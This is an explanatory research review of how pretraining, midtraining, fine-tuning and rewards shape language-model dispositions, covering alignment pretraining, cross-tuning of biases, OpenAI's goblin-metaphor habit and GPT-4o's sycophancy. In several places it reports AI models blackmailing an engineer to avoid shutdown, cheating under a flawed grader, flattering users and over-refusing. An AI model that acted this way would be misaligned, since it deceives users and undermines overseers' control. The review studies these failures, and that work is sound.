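The forecast was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan and in the wrong direction for New York. Training on ordinary data also reduced the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the drop was probably a general effect of fine-tuning that the method cannot detect. In a separate test of unsafe answers, *From Data to Behavior* correctly forecast an increase for all four datasets but ranked them in the wrong order, with the lowest forecasts for the two code datasets, which had the largest actual increases.

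The choice of *α* is a more basic problem. The researchers tried values from 0 to 8 and reported "the best result". If that means the result closest to the known outcome, a developer could not choose *α* the same way before training the model. The forecaster must also know which behaviour to ask about, because questions about favourite animals will not reveal a preference for Reagan.

### Recovering the hidden prompt

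Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, does not need to know the trait in advance. It looks for the system prompt that makes the dataset most predictable. If a teacher with prompt *s\** wrote the data, the expected loss under any other prompt *s* is

*L(s) = constant + KL(p(·|s\*) ‖ p(·|s))*

The divergence is zero when *s* is the original prompt, so with enough data, no other prompt should fit better. Because trying every possible prompt is impossible, SALVE first optimises a set of artificial word vectors in place of the system prompt. It then has the model put these vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

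The prompt SALVE recovered named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When the researchers diluted the animal data with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to favour it. SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a change to its activations rather than from a prompt.

SALVE also identified the preferred animal in datasets that had barely changed the preferences of two Llama models. The same models acquired the preference when Hu and colleagues trained only the weights that turn tokens into vectors, or added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. So when SALVE detects a trait in a dataset, the dataset could teach that trait, but a particular training run may not produce it.

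## Pretraining on stories about AI, and whether later training erases it

In most fine-tuning experiments so far, researchers started from a model that someone else had pretrained, so they could not measure what pretraining contributed. Pretraining text includes a great deal about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. A model might learn from such text what people expect of an AI and then behave that way, a possibility Alex Turner named "self-fulfilling misalignment".

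Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Only the text about AI differed between models. One model got the ordinary mixture. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. Two more got the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions and behaved well in one set and badly in the other.

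The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources about AI safety, and generated thousands of the synthetic documents around each. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These are the shares of misaligned choices before and after post-training, which consisted of SFT and DPO on the public data for Olmo 3:

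| Text about AI | Before, article questions | Before, textbook questions | After, article questions | After, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference before post-training, and the documents about well-behaved AIs created a strong one. Post-training narrowed the gap between the best and worst models on the article questions from 42 points to 22. It also changed their order, so testing only the pretrained models would have led to a wrong prediction. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs was the worst before post-training but ended up better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour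 may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

The timing of the documents also mattered. In another version, the researchers added about 500 million tokens of them at the end, after midtraining. The documents about bad behaviour then raised misaligned choices on the article questions to 74% before post-training and 46% after it. The same kind of document therefore made the finished model worse when it came late and better when it was present throughout, even though the late version used about a tenth as much. A forecast based only on the amount of each kind of text would get the direction of the effect wrong in one of these cases.

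Each model took about 20,000 GPU hours, or roughly $35,000, and the researchers trained only one per condition. Their error bars cover different wordings of the questions, not different seeds. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large for the seed to explain, and similar drops occurred when they added the documents at other stages or to filtered text. The seed could much more easily explain the rise from 45% to 51%.

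Average accuracy on seven capability benchmarks after post-training fell modestly, from 49% to 45% with the good documents present throughout, and to 47% when they came late. Some scores fell more, such as on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where accuracy fell from 66% to 55%. But the model with the bad documents throughout scored 54% on PIQA, so the drop does not seem specific to descriptions of good behaviour.

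The benefit may also be narrow. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on personality tests. Training on classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion reduced the misalignment score far less than training on documents that resembled the test questions.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of these documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model the company released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

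On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller, and all three chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had. The effect was also smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. On tests in open-ended chat, such as whether the model deceives users, models trained on either kind of document scored similarly, and both scored better on average than the model trained without them. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over several steps and may have a chance to cheat or hide something, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning changed the chat and agentic scores more than the documents did.

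OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help simply by making questions of alignment more salient to the model, which would explain why descriptions of bad behaviour also helped. However, the third copy got no extra documents, so the experiment doesn't show whether additional training on ordinary text would have had the same effect.

The two studies' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Tice and colleagues did not run chat or agentic tests. On the questions both studies used, the effect was in the same direction. OpenAI's models may have shown a smaller effect on those questions because they had less room to improve, because they reasoned before answering, or because reinforcement learning had weakened the effect. The smaller number of documents is a less likely reason, since 500 million tokens at the end of training were enough to produce a large effect in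 the 6.9-billion-parameter models. However, OpenAI's model had probably been trained on far more other text.

Anthropic got a more encouraging result on an agentic test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In a simulated office where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

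| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AIs in high-stakes decisions | The same | Claude's constitution and stories |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | SFT and reinforcement learning on harmlessness |
| Main tests | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice, chat and agentic tests | Agentic dilemmas and questions about values |
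| Effect at the end | Large | Small near the documents, absent on agentic tests | Still present |

The difference in reinforcement learning probably matters. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described, by name, the character the model would later play. Combining one company's documents with the other's later training would show which difference matters more, but nobody has done this yet.

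Kutasov and colleagues also found that the actions in a dataset are not always enough to forecast its effect. They fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined to do something unethical, and the rate of misaligned behaviour on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, even though a count of good and bad actions would have given the same forecast for both datasets.

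### When 2% of the examples disagree

Documents about values can have a large effect when the later training data is consistent with more than one set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the limits of this effect in models of up to 110 billion parameters.

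In one experiment, models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter based on fairness, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice of crew. When the two later led to different choices, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

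The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit only 46% of the time. One can picture this with the rule for updating odds,

*new odds = old odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ*

where each *r* is how much better an example fits one motive than the other. An example that fits both equally well has an *r* of 1, so thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. Going from 90% to 13% divides the odds in favour of the charter by about 60. If the 164 contradictory examples contributed equally, each would have to shift the odds by only 2.5%. Training does not literally follow this rule, but it helps to explain why the number of tokens in each stage is a poor guide to its influence.

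In conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who asked it about its values would have missed the change. Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the documents, even when the examples favoured neither motive. In one model without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning. Most of these results come from a single seed.

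### Cross-fostering and cross-tuning

Animal researchers separate the effects of inheritance and upbringing by cross-fostering. For example, they swap some newborn pups between mothers of two mouse strains. If the adopted pups grow up to behave like their birth strain, upbringing cannot be the main reason the strains differ. Careful researchers also move some pups to new mothers of their own strain, in case the move itself affects them. But a resemblance to the birth strain may not be genetic, because the pups developed in their birth mother's womb.

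Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used the same design for language models and called it cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They used three seeds for each of the four combinations, which gave 12 models. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. Each bias has a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic bias.

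Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The seed had a moderate effect, slightly larger on biases than on general knowledge. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but they do not calculate shares of variance. One of their measures, the Calinski–Harabasz index, makes a rough calculation possible. For two groups it is

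*CH = (n − 2) · B / W*

where *n* is the number of models, *B* is the variation between the groups and *W* is the variation within them. The share of the total that goes with the grouping is therefore

*B / (B + W) = CH / (CH + n − 2)*

Grouping the models by pretraining gave an index of 2.753, and grouping them by instruction data gave 1.651. With 12 models, the pretrained model accounts for about 22% of the variance in bias scores and the instruction data for about 14%. If the comparison also included the two original fine-tuned models, the figures would be 19% and 12%. Random groupings explain about 8 to 10%. The seed, particular combinations of model and data, and measurement error account for the remaining variance, nearly two thirds of the total, but the index cannot separate them. Pretraining therefore matters more than the instruction data here, but it does not explain most of the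 variation.

The two pretrained models also differ in size and architecture, which complicates the result much as the prenatal environment complicates cross-fostering studies. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which may have limited the influence of the instruction data. But they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are more alike.

Testing the pretrained models would not have revealed all of these biases. On one measure of how prior beliefs distort logical judgments, OLMo went from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after fine-tuning on its original data, and T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models were biased in the same direction as the fine-tuned model that shared their pretraining. Pretraining apparently influenced how each model responded to instruction data, without producing a visible bias beforehand.

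### Early directions and late changes

Persona vectors also form early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them after 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. Their method works only once the model can write coherent text, so the vectors may form even earlier. The vector for "evil" reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining. The vectors also kept changing, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

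A vector found early in training shows that a model can represent a trait, but not how strongly the finished assistant will display it. In Olmo 3, SFT weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, while the effects of the evil and flattery vectors fell only at the DPO stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

Opinions on public issues follow another pattern. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them repeatedly along the way on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. For each topic they calculated

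*drift = v(end) − v(start)*

where *v* is the average probability that an answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, most of it within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, neutral answers rose by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

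Preference training on a popular dataset usually changed these opinions much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. The preferred and rejected responses in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from the contrast. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with clearly different values, preference training did change the model's opinions, and the result depended on the algorithm.

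Lewontin's point about local analysis also applies here. Preference training appears unimportant for opinions if the preference pairs hardly differ in opinion. It appears important for refusals if many pairs contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, as in Olmo's data. Instruction data might have a greater effect on cognitive biases if researchers chose datasets that taught opposite biases.

### Rewarding good behaviour

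Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour well beyond the tasks that developers train on. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) tested whether good behaviour generalises as broadly as misalignment does. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model had the same amount of training on only the usual data.

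The first model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines. In a narrower experiment where the added conversations were all about health, the model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, for instance, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 14% to 40%. When the researchers kept the varied conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked. The cause was therefore the reward, which a forecaster who had only the conversations would have missed.

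Part of the improvement came from the model refusing more often. It refused 24% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13%, and its refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

To test persistence, they told the models to act as a bad medical adviser. The average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model with the beneficial training and from 0.40 to 0.14 for the comparison model. They also fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice after the beneficial training. Its score on a test of general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the beneficial rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also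 make behaviour harder to change.

Even when training generalises broadly, a model's score on one alignment evaluation may not predict its scores on others. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between different alignment evaluations was only 0.11, so a model's rank on a test of flattery, for example, may be a poor predictor of its rank on a test of cheating.

### The most informative stage for each disposition

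The choice of pretrained model is the best available predictor of cognitive biases, though a weak one. Early pretraining helps predict which traits a model can represent, but not how often it will show them. Opinions on public issues are usually easier to predict from the SFT data, and refusals from the preference data. Conduct in agentic tasks seems to depend most on reinforcement learning, especially on what it rewards.

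As a rule of thumb, a forecaster should look for the last training stage whose data favours one behaviour over another in the situation of interest. In the trading experiment, that stage was midtraining when all the fine-tuning examples were neutral, and fine-tuning once 2% of them were not. Kutasov and colleagues give a similar explanation for why earlier versions of Claude resorted to blackmail. They think safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar agentic situation the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs.

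The rule does not cover every case. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning improved scores on nearly all the chat tests of alignment, though those tasks do not obviously favour honesty. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the 6.9-billion-parameter model better or worse after identical post-training, depending on when they appeared in its training.

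## The goblin metaphors of GPT-5 models

Starting with GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company noticed this habit and then had to work back to its cause. Researchers who choose a model's training data for an experiment, by contrast, usually know in advance which behaviour they want to test.

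### How OpenAI found the source

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that has little to do with what the conversation requires. Identifying one requires a baseline of text written for similar purposes. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since GPT-5.1's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time, and "goblin" was still rare even though its frequency had nearly tripled.

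The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful, wise mentor who uses language to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives OpenAI's figures for each personality:

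| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

The prompt explained some of the whimsy, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. Its researchers compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned a goblin or gremlin with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these creatures higher, with a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets.

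A reward that was indifferent to creatures would show a positive difference in about half of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive, and a fair coin comes up heads at least 16 times in 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The preference is therefore probably real. However, the percentage does not show how large the difference in scores was. Even a small one can have a big effect. If training maximises reward with a penalty for departing from the starting model, the ideal outcome multiplies the odds of a creature answer by

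*e^(u/β)*

where *u* is the extra reward for the creature and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1, an extra reward of 0.37 multiplies the odds by about 40, which is roughly the rise under the Nerdy personality. These values are only illustrative, since OpenAI gives neither *u* nor *β*.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, the researchers tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt. OpenAI reports that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, mentions might rise from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can also change the other.

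The equal spread during training is hard to reconcile with the figures for the released models, in which mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and 1.6-fold under Default. The comparisons differ because the first follows a training run and the second compares released models that people use for different things. Other parts of training may have suppressed the habit outside Nerdy. But OpenAI does not explain the gap, so the equal spread during training is weaker evidence about what ordinary users saw.

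The habit could also spread through reused outputs. OpenAI uses some of its models' answers as data for supervised fine-tuning, so a tic that reinforcement learning has made more common can end up in the data for a later round of training. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The researchers also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons came up too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

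OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5, which had already begun training, launched without a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI posted on GitHub a few days before it explained why.

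A simple formula shows when this kind of reuse makes a habit grow:

*g′ = (1 − m)b + mkg*

Here *g* is the rate of goblin mentions in one model's answers and *g′* is the rate in the next model's. *m* is the share of fine-tuning data that comes from the first model, *b* is the rate in the rest of the data, and *k* is the factor by which rewards or the selection of answers multiply the habit. If half of the data is reused and the rest contains no goblins, the rate halves in each generation without amplification (*k* = 1) and grows by 50% when *k* is 3. Reuse alone would dilute the habit, so the increase in GPT-5.5 suggests that something was still amplifying it. The Nerdy reward is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5's training included it.

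### What the tracing can establish

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and some parts rest on direct measurements, such as the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses. But the company traced the cause after the event, using private data, and has not published retraining experiments that isolate each step. A proper test would require training one model without the Nerdy reward and another with the reward but without reused answers, keeping everything else the same, and repeating each run with several seeds.

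The drop in goblin mentions after OpenAI retired the personality cannot replace that test, because two thirds of the mentions came under the Nerdy prompt. Removing the prompt would have cut the total sharply even if the reward had played no part. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data in the same clean-up, so a goblin-free successor would not show which change was responsible. The account does not explain why the reward favoured creatures, and it includes an acknowledgement that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

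Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the spread of a goblin habit in small open models. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all mentioned a goblin, and varied the system prompt that accompanied the training examples. In one experiment, some models first learned the habit with no system prompt and then again under a persona prompt:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
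|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The figures are averages over three persona prompts. When the models learned the habit only under a persona, they showed it almost exclusively under that persona. One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and mentions were 61.9 percentage points higher under it than elsewhere. After the earlier training, the persona stage also raised mentions under other prompts, by about 22 points. So if GPT-5 models already had a slight general tendency to mention goblins, or acquired one from reused answers, further training under the Nerdy prompt would have been more likely to spread the habit to other prompts.

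OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which can behave differently from the training in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a flawed grader, under a prompt that called the model an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. This result makes OpenAI's account of the spread more believable, although cheating raises the score far more directly than a metaphor does.

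It is also unclear whether a second run of OpenAI's training would have produced goblins again. For *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a toy project, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 times and let it choose its own rewards. Every run used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models included a Party loyalist, a lover of the universe and one that wrote hyphenated nonsense. OpenAI's reward was much less open-ended. If it favoured creatures from the start, training with a new seed would probably have produced them again, but retraining the reward itself might have led to a different favourite word.

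### Inspecting the reward beforehand

OpenAI could make its comparison because it already knew which words to look for. Before training, nobody had a reason to suspect goblins, so an inspector would have had to check every word. For each word *w*, one could calculate

*uplift(w) = average over tasks of [reward with w − reward without w]*

using several answers to each task. With tens of thousands of words to test, the inspector would need a very strict significance threshold, as in studies of the genome. The list of favoured words would still be long, because a reward for playfulness ought to favour many playful words. Someone would have had to pick out "goblin" as a problem, and also to foresee that the habit would spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

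Rare words are also hard to test for. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, a sample of 100 answers has only about a 10% chance of including one. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for a reward model's biases in 50 pairs of answers, which may be enough to find common patterns but not a word this rare. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) avoids the problem by scoring every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A good score for "goblin" would have been a clue, but the reward for a one-word answer may differ from the reward for a goblin in a metaphor about software.

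Automated searches find some biases that nobody has specified. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a public preference benchmark and recovered known biases related to length and formatting. In one of six subsets, however, none of its 95 candidate features was significant, and the search could not show whether the subset had no superficial bias or one that the features could not express. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as preferences for the styles of particular models. A developer could therefore have safely predicted that the Nerdy reward would have some unwanted preference, but not which one. Goodfire's method found a goblin habit that the researchers had planted.

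The habit would have been easier to catch in the finished model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has a new model write the next reply to the opening parts of past conversations with users, then audits the replies. If the developer also counted every word and compared the counts with those of the previous model, "goblin" would stand out even if nobody had thought to look for it. This would forecast what users will see, but it requires a trained model, so it is not a prediction from the training setup.

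### The flattery of GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had missed a more serious change that would have been much easier to predict. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery.

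A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight each reward has:

| Weight of main reward | Weight of user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

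If one change moves a tenth of the weight to user feedback, the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one. A second such change reverses their order, which corresponds to crossing a boundary on Alberch's map. A developer who tested each change separately would have missed the problem.

The system prompt may have contributed too. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said was the flattering version's system prompt, which told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI first responded with a new system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm, but a new prompt can reduce a behaviour that the old one didn't cause.

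The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour and in an A/B test with a small number of users. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery, although employees had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag flattery. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. There were also signs of trouble before the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received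 in March from people who had had "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT.

OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April. It then added tests for flattery to its launch process, planned an optional trial phase for users, and promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

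Someone who knew only that OpenAI was adding a reward for thumbs-up ratings could have predicted more flattery, though not how much. OpenAI had no test for flattery. Such a test would not have detected the goblin metaphors, and nobody had thought of them as a possible failure to test for. In both cases, people who used the models noticed something odd before formal tests detected it.

### Pleiotropy and inheritance

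Geneticists are used to side effects of this kind. Pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits. Untreated phenylketonuria, for instance, damages the brain and often also lightens the hair and skin, because the faulty enzyme normally makes a raw material for pigment. Breeders who select for one trait can therefore change another. In the simplest case, the change in the second trait is

*Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁*

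where *β₁* is the strength of selection on the first trait and *G₁₂* is the genetic covariance between the two, which measures how far the same genetic differences affect both.

The comparison with genetics suggests that the goblin metaphors were a side effect of OpenAI's selection for playfulness, but the reward might have favoured the word "goblin" itself. OpenAI's audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. A test would be to replace "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and score them again. If the reward fell, the word was at least partly selected for directly.

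Pleiotropy is a better description of the spread between prompts. In 1952 the geneticist Douglas Falconer proposed treating one trait in two environments as two correlated traits, and goblin mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt fit this idea well. A developer can measure a rough counterpart of the correlation before training. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's average activations under a training prompt with its activations under no system prompt. Over 15 prompts and four habits, a greater distance between the two went with less spread, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in two models. The researchers regard distance as a guide to which prompts will confine a habit best, but not as an estimate of how far it will spread.

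A developer can also weaken the link between the two traits, which breeders find much harder. When Zhao and colleagues taught a Qwen model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned them in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. They then added a penalty for any change in the model's answers when there was no system prompt. The rate under other prompts fell to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%.

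The comparison with inheritance is looser because a model's answers can become part of the next model's training setup, whereas animals do not inherit what their parents learned. Training on those answers is more like young animals copying adults, except that a developer can search everything the next model will learn from and remove what it should not copy.

Removing the visible words may not be enough, though. In the experiments with owls, a preference for owls passed from one copy of a model to another through data that never mentioned them. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 shares its starting weights with the models that generated its fine-tuning data. If it does, answers from a model that often mentions goblins could still pass on some of the habit after a filter has removed every mention. OpenAI could test this by fine-tuning one copy of the starting model on the filtered answers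 and another on answers from a model without the habit, then comparing how often each copy mentions goblins.
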